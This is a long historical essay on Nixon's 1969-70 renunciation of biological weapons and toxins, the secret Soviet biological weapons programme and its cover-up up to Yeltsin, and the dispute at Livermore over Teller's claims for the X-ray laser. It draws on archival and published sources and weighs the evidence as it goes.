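After Nixon's election, Kissinger ran into Meselson at Boston airport and asked him what to do about the subject. Meselson offered to write him some papers. He also sent Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space. The Meselson CBW Archive's *1969* lists Kissinger's letter of thanks, dated 23 June. Meselson says that Kissinger passed the novel to Nixon and that it made a big impression.

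His influence on the November decision is hard to establish. The only 1969 paper among the archive's key documents, on the page *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*, is about the Geneva Protocol. His argument about cheap weapons is not among the pros and cons that Kissinger sent to Nixon. It did come up briefly on 30 October, when everyone agreed that a country could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones. The science advisers' recommendations are closer to what Nixon ordered.

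### What the Joint Chiefs wanted

Accounts differ on the Joint Chiefs' position. In one, Laird found them receptive to giving up the weapons. According to the minutes of 30 October, they favoured a full capability, and before the council met, Kissinger wrote to Nixon that they alone opposed the defensive option.

*U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes of that council meeting, held on 18 November. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, began by defending the stockpile. He said the agents and delivery systems cost only $7 million a year, and that Pine Bluff could start production in 30 days but would take two to three years to reactivate if it closed. The chiefs therefore wanted to keep the stocks and the option to produce more. DuBridge replied that the weapons' value for retaliation was unclear, since an attack might take two weeks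 to become apparent and the response another two. Later in the meeting, Wheeler said the chiefs did not feel as strongly about biological weapons as about chemical ones, and would like a minimal research programme "pointed to defense".

The documents support the minutes' version up to that point. The chiefs formally opposed the change, then gave way when they found they were alone. Laird may have known beforehand that they would not fight hard, which would explain the other account. But the chiefs were not generally willing to make concessions, and when toxins came up two months later, they again asked for the widest option.

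Laird was willing to give up biological weapons because he wanted to keep chemical weapons, which he thought necessary for deterrence. He feared that the public's dislike of the two together would lead to the loss of both. "We are on the verge of losing our CW capability," he told the council, meaning chemical warfare. He asked Nixon to separate the subjects, renounce biological warfare and continue with immunisation and research. Laird belonged to the cautious group on biological weapons but was closer to the expansionists on chemical weapons.

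Nixon agreed with most of this. Under the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), issued on 25 November, the United States gave up all use of biological weapons, including incapacitating ones, and limited its work to defensive research. It kept its chemical weapons for retaliation and promised not to use them first. The memorandum also abolished the term "chemical and biological warfare". Laird had to recommend how to dispose of the biological stocks, and a committee of under secretaries had to review both programmes every year. Nixon also supported the aims of a British draft treaty against biological warfare and agreed to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate.

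One clause allowed whatever offensive research was necessary to work out what defences the country needed. This was a concession to a real difficulty Vannoy had raised in October, that nobody could test a defence without a weapon to test it against. McRae answered that defensive research could stop short of engineering a weapon for production.

### The second round, over toxins

The November decision did not settle how to treat toxins. The fact that bacteria, shellfish and snakes make them suggests that they are biological weapons, but they are more like chemical weapons in that they do not reproduce or spread from person to person. In December Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff reported that the stockpile included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin. The Joint Chiefs thought that only one of the toxins the country held, which caused something like severe food poisoning, was worth developing.

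On 31 December Kissinger ordered a second study, due in just over two weeks. Under its three options, the government could keep the right to make and stockpile any toxin, keep that right only for toxins that chemists could synthesise, or limit itself to defensive research. When officials met on 29 January 1970, Kissinger first had to ask what a toxin was. Not all the answers were good, and Mauroni is scathing about officials who could not tell a toxin from a disease.

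Kissinger asked whether keeping every toxin would in effect nullify Nixon's November decision to renounce biological weapons. McRae warned that a factory growing bacteria for their toxins could let the country back into biological production "by the back door". Because masks protected well against toxins, toxins would work best in a surprise attack, which Nixon had already ruled out for chemical weapons. Kissinger was drawn to the middle option, which banned toxins made from bacteria but allowed synthetic ones, since banning both might mean checking the whole chemical arsenal for substances that also occur in nature. But under this option the same poison would be legal or illegal depending on how it was made, and Frank Shakespeare, head of the government's overseas information agency, foresaw vast public relations problems.

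The agencies' final positions were much like those of November, though Laird had changed his. His department wanted to keep research into synthetic toxins, and the chiefs wanted to reserve the right to develop and stockpile toxins made by either method. The State Department, by Meselson's account, wanted to renounce all toxins. Kissinger recommended the middle course. Meselson guesses that Kissinger did not want a fight with Laird, whose support he needed on other issues.

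Nixon chose the complete ban in February, at his retreat in Key Biscayne, Florida. Meselson had sent Kissinger a paper called "What Policy for Toxins?" Its section on the President's authority and credibility quoted a newspaper editorial's question about how the President could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism. Meselson says Kissinger later told him that nothing else in the paper had mattered to Nixon. Nixon had renounced only the first use of nerve gas, but most newspaper readers would have missed the distinction.

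This is a second-hand story told half a century later, and Meselson had a stake in it. But it fits the January minutes, in which Kissinger and Shakespeare were already worrying about how toxins would affect the November announcement. Meselson's paper probably strengthened an argument that officials had already begun to make.

### Whether Nixon gave up anything of value

The cautious group may have won because the weapons were of little use to a country with nuclear arms. The council staff wrote that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility" because they were unreliable, slow to act and redundant in a nuclear war. Kissinger remarked in October that the programme's low priority was already a form of tacit arms control.

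Nixon said publicly that biological weapons had unpredictable consequences and might cause global epidemics. Tucker disputes this, arguing that the Army's trials had shown its agents to be fairly predictable and that none of them spread from person to person. He thinks Nixon's renunciation was partly a misleading signal to poorer countries that the weapons were not worth having. If so, Meselson's argument about cheap weapons may have influenced the decision more than the official papers suggest. Tucker also suspects that Nixon wanted to deflect criticism of the Vietnam War and to protect the chemical arsenal. Laird's remarks to the council support at least the latter motive.

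Even if the Pacific trials proved that a germ cloud could infect a city, biological weapons may still have been unnecessary, because the United States could already destroy cities faster and more certainly with nuclear weapons. Tucker's evidence therefore undermines Nixon's stated reasons more than it undermines the argument that the weapons were redundant.

Chemical weapons went through the same review, with the same officials, in the same month. Laird and the chiefs wanted to keep them, and Nixon did. This suggests that the review would not have ended a weapons programme the military valued highly, and that the procedure alone does not explain why the biological programme ended.

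American nuclear weapons had made biological weapons largely redundant for years, but the Army had kept testing and stockpiling them. Their low value therefore does not explain why the programme ended when it did. Outsiders had little reason to ask what the weapons were for, and the programme's own people had no reason to raise the question. Public criticism gave Laird a reason to ask. Memorandum 59 then required the programme's defenders to justify the weapons in front of other agencies, and they made a weak case. During the review, the government also stopped replacing agents as they decayed, so delay no longer favoured the programme.

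Low military value does not fully explain the decision to give up toxins. They were worth even less to the military than the other biological weapons, yet the chiefs still asked to keep the right to make them, and Kissinger was prepared to give them part of what they wanted. Nixon seems to have decided against toxins because he did not want to look as if he had gone back on his word. He had enjoyed the praise for the first decision, and had told Kissinger to point out to the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved it.

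### Carrying out the order

Laird's department planned the disposal quickly. In July 1970 Laird told Nixon that the department would destroy all its biological agents, toxins and associated weapons, including 220 pounds of anthrax. The department would also halve research spending from about $20 million a year to $10 million, and hand the Fort Detrick laboratories and the Pine Bluff plant to the health department. The health department took over Pine Bluff in 1971 and used it for research on poisons. Tucker writes that the United States had destroyed its whole stockpile within about three years.

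The purpose of the remaining research was harder to define. In July 1970, Guhin told Kissinger that there was confusion about whether any of it needed to be secret, and cited Kissinger's own statements as examples. Guhin wanted the annual review to include any classified work. In February 1971, Irwin sent Nixon the first such review on behalf of the under secretaries (Irwin 1971, *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Program*). They promised to keep monitoring the programmes and recommended a committee to define the research more precisely and decide which parts to classify.

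From 1952 to 1970 the CIA worked with Fort Detrick on biological agents for assassinations, with Fidel Castro as the best-known target. In 1975 a Senate committee investigating the intelligence agencies revealed that the CIA had kept a small store of germs and toxins, in apparent violation of Nixon's orders. An inventory from a CIA building listed 100 grams of anthrax, and other papers found there listed shellfish toxin. Wampler says the store also held smallpox and the bacteria that cause botulism.

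By weight, the CIA's anthrax was about a thousandth of what the Army had declared, so the agency had not preserved a military arsenal. But 100 grams is far more than a murder would require, and the CIA could not plausibly claim ignorance of the ban. Its director, Richard Helms, had attended the council meeting, and his post was on the distribution list for the November memorandum. Under that memorandum, Helms was to watch other countries' biological programmes and Laird was to deal with the American stocks. It did not require each agency to certify that it had no stocks left.

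In January 1970 Kissinger asked whether the other side could tell that American research was only for defence. Vannoy said it could not without fairly full inspection. More than 100 countries agreed in 1972 to a treaty banning biological weapons, but they never agreed on how to verify it. Wampler thinks the disclosures about the CIA probably helped motivate the Soviet programme, though by 1975 that programme was already growing in secret.

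## The Soviet biological weapons programme, 1971–92

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in April 1972, soon after its leaders secretly approved a large expansion of their own programme. The expanded programme ran until at least 1992. It lasted so long partly because most officials who might have objected did not know about it.

The Red Army began work on biological weapons in 1928, but by the late 1960s the programme was small and produced little. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, cites the scientist Igor Domaradskij as recalling that the military command had considered closing it. Some officials in the Defence Ministry argued that the programme was not solving problems and that growing nuclear forces made it unnecessary, but they lost. Nixon's staff had more success with much the same argument against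 the American programme in 1969.

Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention banned research and provided for on-site inspections. Moscow opposed the idea until 1971. American and Soviet negotiators then removed both provisions from the final text (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). Without inspections, a government that broke the treaty had little to fear unless one of its own people talked. When the Soviet government ratified the treaty in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

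### Ovchinnikov's offer

Yuri Ovchinnikov was a biochemist who became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties, and was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's small ruling committee. Soviet biology was far behind the West because Stalin and then Khrushchev had suppressed ordinary genetics until 1964 in favour of the theories of an agronomist, Trofim Lysenko. Ovchinnikov wanted to catch up and seems to have decided that promising weapons was the quickest way to get the money. In one story, which may be apocryphal, he said that the party's Central Committee would refuse to pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed considered him the programme's most influential advocate.

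In 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee urging a long-term effort to develop biological weapons with the new genetics. The best description of this memorandum comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, who later directed a weapons institute, but he knew its contents only from friends in the Academy. In his lecture slides for the University of Maryland (2013), Leitenberg names three other scientists behind it and calls their motive parochial, a competition for research funds.

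Ovchinnikov's sponsor in the armed forces was Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor who had directed the germ programme since the 1950s and had to answer doubters in his own ministry. By several accounts Ovchinnikov had little personal interest in weapons, but Smirnov offered him a customer who could pay for his science, which Smirnov could use as a reason to expand a stagnant programme.

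The political leaders did little to test the two men's claims. Leonid Brezhnev, the party's general secretary, disliked military questions and left decisions about weapons to the Defence Ministry. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably argued that the United States had only pretended to end its biological weapons programme in 1969 and had moved the work to companies and universities. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, and a sceptical general would have found this claim hard to disprove. A top-secret decree of 1971 ordered the military work and the creation of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that would do much of the research. Another decree, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry, so Ovchinnikov also got the civilian science he wanted.

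Much of this account is inference, because the records of the decision are still closed and the scientists who gave interviews did not have the clearance to know how the leaders reached it. Leitenberg dates the decision to the end of 1971, while Zilinskas says only that it came between 1969 and 1971. The evidence that Ovchinnikov lobbied for the programme is fairly good, but nobody has produced a record of what Smirnov told the General Staff.

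American intelligence may have helped the expansionist group by accident. From about 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviets false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its germ programme. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their joint history of the programme, suggested this may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later Leitenberg concluded from his interviews with former officials that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee papers available to him never mention the American claim, but the earliest of them date from 1986, so its absence is weak evidence about 1971.

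### Who ran the programme, and what for

| Body | Part in the programme |
|---|---|
| Politburo and Central Committee | Approved the main decrees; a few Central Committee staff handled the papers, which called the subject "Special Problems" |
| Military-Industrial Commission | Oversaw the development of all Soviet weapons, from building the factory to delivering the weapon |
| 15th Directorate of the General Staff, in the Defence Ministry | Directed the programme and ran military institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk |
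| Biopreparat | Developed new strains behind a civilian cover, at about 45 sites; reported in secret to the 15th Directorate |
| Ministries of Agriculture and Health | Agriculture worked on weapons against livestock and crops; Health ran the network of anti-plague institutes and studied substances that disturb the body's own chemical signals |
| Foreign Ministry | Denied to other governments that the programme existed |

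Leitenberg and Zilinskas disagree about the Military-Industrial Commission's role in the original decision. Zilinskas thinks it had no say, because the science was new to it, and became essential only later. Leitenberg suspects it was involved from the start.

Members at a US House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing, published as *Assessing the Biological Weapons Threat* (2014), put the programme's workforce at an estimated 60,000 people at its height. Seven or eight factories were ready to make thousands of tons of agents within a year if the leadership expected a major war. By 1990 the programme had tested genetically modified strains, but its stockpiles still held only older, unmodified ones.

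Outsiders still do not know how the Defence Ministry meant to use its biological weapons. The weapons were spray tanks for medium bombers and small bombs dropped in clusters. According to Leitenberg, these could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska, so the targets must have been in Europe or China. Zilinskas suggests that the generals wanted smallpox or plague to use on Americans who had survived a nuclear war, but the programme seems to have had no means of delivering either disease to them.

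Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, thought the Soviet Union was acquiring a biological warhead for the SS-18, an intercontinental missile, and described work done on it in 1988. According to the University of Maryland slides, that work had begun in the 1970s, stalled and was never finished, and Alibek did not mention it when American officials debriefed him. The subtitle of his memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), calls him "the man who ran it", but he was second in command of one part of the programme. Missiles belonged to the Defence Ministry, so his testimony about them carries less weight than his testimony about laboratories.

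Leitenberg raises the possibility that the weapons had no clear purpose and that the programme's managers simply kept enlarging it. The closed archives may hold war plans that would prove him wrong. In Washington, Kissinger had made the Joint Chiefs' representative explain in front of other agencies when the United States would use biological weapons. No known Soviet record shows an outsider asking the 15th Directorate when the Soviet Union would use its own.

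### What the programme's own people did not know

Biopreparat used cover stories, which its managers called legends. Most people heard that an institute did civilian work, and about 15 per cent of the work was civilian. Those who needed to know more heard that it developed defences against germ attack. Only holders of a special clearance learned officially that the work was for weapons. At Vector, the large virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of 4,200 staff had this clearance.

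The cover stories probably fooled fewer people than these figures suggest. Domaradskij, who headed Biopreparat's research council, said only a complete innocent could have failed to understand the purpose of the work. But scientists could guess they were making weapons without knowing the weapons were illegal. Biopreparat scientists later said nobody had told them about the treaty. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported in 1975 that the treaty had come into force but did not print the articles that set out the ban.

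Pasechnik had run a Leningrad institute for Biopreparat since 1975. In *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, Urban (1993) reports him saying that no one told him directly what the institute was for, and that he worked it out from top-secret papers sent to him. He learned only after defecting that the work broke a treaty.

The army's scientists heard about the treaty, but their superiors told them that the Americans were cheating and that their duty was to defend the motherland. The KGB, the Soviet security service, gave similar briefings at Biopreparat but never offered evidence. Two KGB departments in every institute controlled the documents and all communications, so a scientist who doubted the claim had no safe way to check it or to find out who else doubted it.

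Compartmentation also kept the programme secret from people with more power than the scientists. Even on the General Staff, probably only a few officers knew in 1971 that an expansion was being considered. Once the treaty was signed, the programme's illegality became a reason to classify it even more strictly than nuclear weapons. Its managers now had a reason to hide it from diplomats and lawyers, who could have used the treaty to argue against it.

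In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from the military plant in Sverdlovsk and drifted over part of the city and nearby villages. Soviet officials blamed the resulting deaths on natural causes such as tainted meat, and kept to that explanation for more than a decade. According to the National Security Archive, American analysts re-examined satellite images from that spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound.

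### The Politburo's timetable

Most of what historians know about the later decisions comes from Vitaly Katayev, an engineer on the Central Committee staff who kept thousands of pages of working papers. The Hoover Institution's *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* describes him as a defence industry official and an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985. Katayev was a deputy to Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the defence industry, so his papers show the cover-up from the participants' side.

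By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing the biological weapons. Talks on a chemical weapons treaty had made it likely that foreign inspectors would one day visit Soviet plants. The Politburo set a timetable of about eighteen months to destroy the stockpiles and the machines that filled the bombs. The Defence Ministry and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions, into 1990, and destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989.

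The Politburo wanted to remove what inspectors might find, but it did not order an end to advanced research. CISSM, the Maryland research centre where Leitenberg works, writes in its summary of the joint history that Gorbachev tried to end the programme and failed. This seems too generous to him for the years before 1990. The managers did delay the destruction of the stockpiles, but even if they had obeyed fully, the laboratories would have kept running.

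### Pasechnik's defection and the protest of May 1990

On 6 October 1989 a delegation of American scientists met Soviet colleagues in Moscow to discuss how to control biological weapons. The National Academy of Sciences (1989) records that they met at the Shemyakin Institute, which Ovchinnikov had once directed. Government decrees had made the institute one of the Soviet academy's main participants in the secret programme. Later that month Pasechnik defected while on a business trip to Britain. He told Urban that the work disgusted him and that he wanted to help stop it.

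Soviet officials expected Pasechnik to talk and began to argue about what to admit. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) contains eight of the Katayev papers, which record this argument almost week by week. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry sent fifteen people a draft resolution that proposed telling Western governments the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans.

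Dmitri Yazov, the Defence Minister, objected five days later. He wrote that there had been no accident at the military compound, and that an exchange would contradict all the Soviet Union's statements that it had never had such weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the passage as "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Katayev and a colleague then complained that Karpov had had no right to disclose the information.

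Yazov's second argument would have applied to any admission, however small. Each past denial had become a reason for the next one. The Foreign Ministry, a cautious group in this dispute, was weak because it depended on the Defence Ministry for its facts and had no sponsor willing to overrule Yazov.

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest, saying that they knew of a large secret programme. Gorbachev asked Zaikov for an explanation and received it the next day, in a letter also addressed to the Foreign Minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Zaikov admitted that by 1985 the military had "12 recipes and means for using them", and said that the Americans were doing the same. He also included some false information. Hoffman calls the letter very selective and concludes that Soviet officials lied to each other and to the president.

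The slides list only four men who knew everything: Gorbachev, Zaikov, Yazov and Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB. The last three also helped to write Shevardnadze's instructions for his talks with James Baker, the American Secretary of State. The CC CPSU Politburo (1990) approved the instructions on 16 May, on the basis of a note from these three, Shevardnadze and two others. The men with the most to hide therefore helped to control what Shevardnadze could tell the Americans.

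On 17 May Shevardnadze took Baker sightseeing in Zagorsk, a town with a famous monastery and, nearby, the army's institute for virus weapons. In the car Baker handed him a paper on the Soviet programme. Zaikov had written to Shevardnadze two days earlier, but Baker recalled Shevardnadze saying that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out".

Officials met in Zaikov's office on 27 and 30 July to prepare a fuller answer. The draft, *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), states, "We have no biological weapons." It offers visits to any site the Americans had named and says Moscow was considering a law to punish anyone who broke the treaty. Shevardnadze repeated the denial to Baker on 1 August. In his memoirs he alluded to "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here" and added that lying is always unproductive.

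The Military-Industrial Commission and Biopreparat also drafted a formal reply to the protest, and Alibek took it to Karpov. According to the slides, Karpov told him, "I know who you are, and I know what you do," and said that none of the reply was true. The story presumably comes from Alibek, but it fits the January papers, which show that Karpov had already tried to admit a little more than the military would allow.

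### Whether Gorbachev was deceived

One interpretation is that the programme's managers deceived Gorbachev. They missed his deadlines, the KGB controlled much of the information that reached him, and Zaikov's letter was partly false. Leitenberg writes that military officers habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo.

But Gorbachev knew enough to act. Leitenberg is certain from the Politburo papers that Gorbachev knew of an illegal offensive programme when he denied it to President Bush, Prime Minister Thatcher and Baker. Hoffman is more cautious and finds Gorbachev's role unclear before May 1990. After Zaikov's letter, Gorbachev could not plausibly claim ignorance. Western leaders and officials raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. According to the slides, Gorbachev first promised to find out, then said that the Soviet Union had no such weapons, and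 added that he had heard the Americans did.

Gorbachev's position in those months was very weak. The Warsaw Pact was collapsing, the Baltic republics wanted independence, food was short in the cities, and by late 1990 he was relying on the KGB and the army for support. Leitenberg thinks this weakness is the best available explanation for his failure. It is a less convincing explanation for 1986 to 1989, when Gorbachev was strong enough to make the military accept deep cuts in missiles and was preparing to give up 40,000 tanks, yet the Politburo still planned to keep the biological research.

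Gorbachev was unwilling to confront the programme's managers over what he knew, though they probably misled him about its size and how fast they were dismantling it. He could give up missiles in public and take credit for it, but to give up biological weapons openly, he would have had to admit that his government had broken a treaty throughout his time in office.

Britain and the United States may have made it easier for Gorbachev to avoid this. Christopher Davis, who helped to debrief Pasechnik for British intelligence, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Bush and Thatcher had chosen to handle the matter secretly so that Moscow could comply without humiliation. They also did not want to weaken Gorbachev further. Secrecy spared him embarrassment abroad, but no Soviet legislator or newspaper could cite the protest to oppose the programme. Public exposure might have helped the programme's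 opponents or the hardliners who tried to overthrow him in August 1991.

British and American experts first visited some of the sites in January 1991. They left more suspicious than they had come.

### Yeltsin's order

Boris Yeltsin, who took over in Moscow when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, had less reason to keep the programme secret. He publicly admitted in 1992, under American pressure, that there had been an offensive programme, and on 11 April he signed a decree ending it. CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention* lists an *Izvestiya* report on the ban from later that month, headlined "This Means Work Was Under Way And We Were Deceived".

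Most of the people who had to carry out Yeltsin's order to end the programme had run it. Two of its heads had advised him to continue it. He put a commission headed by an official named Kuntsevich in charge. He later promised Western governments that he would dismiss Kuntsevich and three others, but he never did.

By August the British and American foreign ministers, Douglas Hurd and Lawrence Eagleburger, doubted that anyone was obeying the decree. In a private letter that Urban obtained, they told their Russian counterpart that parts of the programme seemed to be continuing without Yeltsin's knowledge, including work towards industrial production of a plague strain resistant to 16 antibiotics. Their evidence came from intelligence sources and was not public, but Russian behaviour did little to refute it. When Urban visited Pasechnik's old institute that December, its new director denied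 that it had ever had direct contact with making biological weapons, although the Foreign Ministry had already named Leningrad to the United Nations as one of the research sites. Grigory Berdennikov, a deputy foreign minister, said, "When we speak to those people they say 'no'. So what can we do?" and admitted that his ministry did not really know what Biopreparat was doing.

In September 1992 Russia promised Britain and the United States access to the Defence Ministry's biological sites. Both sides had accepted reciprocal visits, and Russian negotiators used this to demand access to American facilities, knowing Washington would refuse. The talks ended in 1996. Leitenberg thinks Yeltsin either was never serious or was completely incompetent, so it is unclear how much his generals had to hide from him. As of 2014, no foreign inspector had entered the three military institutes, and under Vladimir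 Putin the Russian government has gone back to saying that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

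## Missile defence in the 1980s: the X-ray laser at Livermore and the Soviet reply

Gorbachev never confronted the managers of the biological weapons programme, but in the same years he stopped backing much of what another part of the Soviet defence industry wanted. Its design bureaus hoped to match the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the American effort to build a shield against nuclear missiles, which President Reagan announced on 23 March 1983. Scientists in both countries warned their governments that the technology was much further off than its promoters claimed. In the United States, the man in charge of the X-ray laser, the most ambitious weapon, tried to correct what officials had heard about it and eventually resigned his post. In the Soviet Union, similar doubts helped Gorbachev accept missile cuts while SDI continued.

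### A laser powered by a bomb

A laser pumps energy into atoms, which then release it as a narrow beam. A powerful X-ray beam needs a huge amount of energy at once, so physicists at Livermore, the laboratory Teller had campaigned to create, proposed to get it from a nuclear explosion. The bomb would pump the material around it, which would emit a burst of X-rays an instant before the blast destroyed the device. *Star Warriors* (Broad, 1985) describes how the young physicist Peter Hagelstein had wanted to build an X-ray laser for biology and medicine, and in the process invented one that a bomb could pump.

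The designers measured progress by brightness, the power a beam carries per unit of solid angle. A laser of brightness B delivers an intensity of B/r² to a target at distance r, so a missile twice as far away receives a quarter as much. Livermore's first design, Excalibur, had a much lower brightness goal than Super-Excalibur, a different idea that came out of calculations in 1984.

Air stops X-rays, so the laser could only hit targets above about 80 km. A missile whose engines burned out below that height would escape the laser during launch. But the nuclear bomb that powered the laser was light for the energy it released, so a rocket might carry the weapon into space at short notice.

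### Teller's letters and Woodruff's corrections

Roy Woodruff ran nuclear design at Livermore from 1980 and was responsible for the X-ray laser. Teller was a consultant there, and the physicist Lowell Wood was his protégé. Teller also had his own access to Washington. According to *The strategic offense initiative?* (Westwick, 2008), Teller's July 1982 letter to Reagan helped to spark the President's interest in missile defence.

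The fullest record of the dispute is *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. On 22 December 1983 Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that three quantities measured in a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, and that the laser was ready for engineering. Six days later Woodruff drafted a correction. He wanted to change the phrase to "solid qualitative agreement", which implied a poorer understanding of the physics, and to add that nobody had yet established a military use. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that he not send it. Batzel told the auditors that Keyworth was a physicist, had been briefed on the programme and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

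Teller made much bolder claims a year later. On 28 December 1984 he told Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, that "a single X-ray laser module the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. He told Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, that with moderate support and considerable luck Super-Excalibur might be possible in principle within a few years. Livermore had not yet tested the concept in a nuclear explosion.

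Woodruff drafted a letter to Nitze calling such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely." He wrote that at current funding even the original Excalibur would not reach its brightness goal that century. He added that about $150 million a year for several years might achieve it, but that a full weapon system would take longer and cost several billion dollars. Batzel again preferred that Woodruff not send the letter. He did not dispute the physics, but he thought requests for money should go through the Department of Energy, and he suggested that Woodruff see Nitze in person.

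Woodruff did so on 7 February 1985, for about two hours, and left nothing in writing. He never wrote to McFarlane, because he assumed Batzel would object. In April Wood briefed William Casey, the director of the CIA, using both artists' drawings of the laser in use and test results that Livermore later found to be wrong. Woodruff could not get a meeting with Casey.

Although Batzel acted as a gatekeeper, Woodruff told Keyworth and Nitze in person much of what he had wanted to write. This still left him at a disadvantage, because officials could file Teller's letters or pass them to colleagues, but they had no written record of Woodruff's answer to Nitze. George Dacey, one of two physicists whom the Energy Department later asked to investigate, thought that Batzel had acted within his authority but conceded that the record would have been more complete if Woodruff had documented his views.

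Woodruff gave up his post in October 1985. In an April 1987 grievance, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987), he wrote that staying would have lent his "personal technical credibility" to Teller and Wood's claims. He accused Batzel of then downgrading him to an entry-level analyst and barring him from assignments that would make him visible. When *Science* reported in 1985 that miscalibrated instruments had cast doubt on a laser test, Batzel denied that this had anything to do with Woodruff's move.

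Woodruff had wanted to settle the matter within the University of California, which ran the laboratory for the government. It became public in October 1987, when a group of scientists who mostly opposed SDI released his grievance. They also released a memorandum by a university official, who had suggested getting Woodruff to make his complaint so bureaucratic that it "wouldn't sell" on the television programme *60 Minutes*.

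### How far Teller had exaggerated

Teller gave the auditors a reasonable defence of his first letter. He said the tests had settled the basic scientific question of whether anyone could make an X-ray laser at all, and that to a theoretical physicist the rest was engineering. The later letters were full of qualifiers such as "in principle". GAO also found that Woodruff and other Livermore managers had made statements similar to most of those Woodruff objected to. In January 1984 Woodruff had told Keyworth and others that two of the three test results were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions, a stronger phrase than Teller's. In 1982 and 1983 the laser's programme leader had given White House advisers dates for Excalibur that fell within the period Teller later named, though those dates assumed budgets the programme never received.

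Dacey and the Energy Department's other investigator, John Foster, had concluded in 1987 that Teller and Wood were optimistic but spoke for themselves and not for the laboratory. Officials including Keyworth, McFarlane and Nitze felt that nobody had misled them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Dacey had been president of Sandia, another weapons laboratory, and Foster had directed Livermore itself. Officials also had a reason not to admit to having been misled, since they would have looked foolish.

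A larger weakness of the auditors' comparison was that they took the laboratory's official statements as their standard and did not check whether those statements, or Teller's, were correct. If the managers had also oversold the laser, as they had some reason to do when asking for money, the audit could not have revealed it. GAO found no official date for Super-Excalibur, and it did not search the laboratory's records for any claim like the one about the desk-sized module. Batzel had told a House committee in February 1986 that no data supported that claim, and he told the auditors that no data refuted it either.

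Most of the Livermore scientists who gave GAO an opinion thought achieving Super-Excalibur within a few years was conceivable or not impossible. That is a very low standard for advice to an arms negotiator, who needs to know how likely a weapon is before deciding what to trade for it. Woodruff's complaint therefore seems weak for 1983 but strong for 1984.

The political reaction mostly favoured Teller. Energy Secretary John Herrington said "I put my money on Dr. Teller" and that scientists should fight out such disputes inside the laboratory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. Woodruff had first tried to do that. According to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989), Representative Pete Stark asked GAO to retract its report as biased. GAO refused but acknowledged that some of the scientists might have changed their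 minds since. Woodruff became head of Livermore's treaty verification work in December 1987 and moved to Los Alamos in 1990.

### The physicists' study and the end of the project

The best outside judgement came from the American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, which authorised a study of beam weapons in November 1983. Nicolaas Bloembergen, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on lasers, and Kumar Patel, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser, chaired the study group. A few members worked for weapons laboratories, but most came from universities and private industry, and the group had access to secret data.

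In return for that access, the group had to accept a security review of its report. Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons* recounts that the group submitted what it considered an unclassified report in September 1986, and that the SDI office judged about half of it secret. In March 1987 the office returned a version with cuts the group thought unacceptable, then restored some of the material after negotiations. Some of the office's own staff had pushed hard to get the report out. The report appeared on 23 April 1987, four years after Reagan's speech.

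*Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, by Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and colleagues, concluded that "even in the best of circumstances" it would take a decade or more of intensive research to learn whether beam weapons could work as a defence. Every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality, and excimer lasers needed pulses ten thousand times more energetic. Scientists had demonstrated an X-ray laser, but nobody had proved that a militarily useful one was possible. Woodruff had wanted to tell Keyworth much the same thing in December 1983. The group also thought that defeating such weapons might be easier and cheaper than building them.

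SDI's supporters disputed this. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos published a more optimistic paper within weeks. In *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study*, Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel (1987) debated whether the group had been too pessimistic. Teller complained that the society had refused to print replies from SDI's technical staff alongside the report, and called this a failure of free speech.

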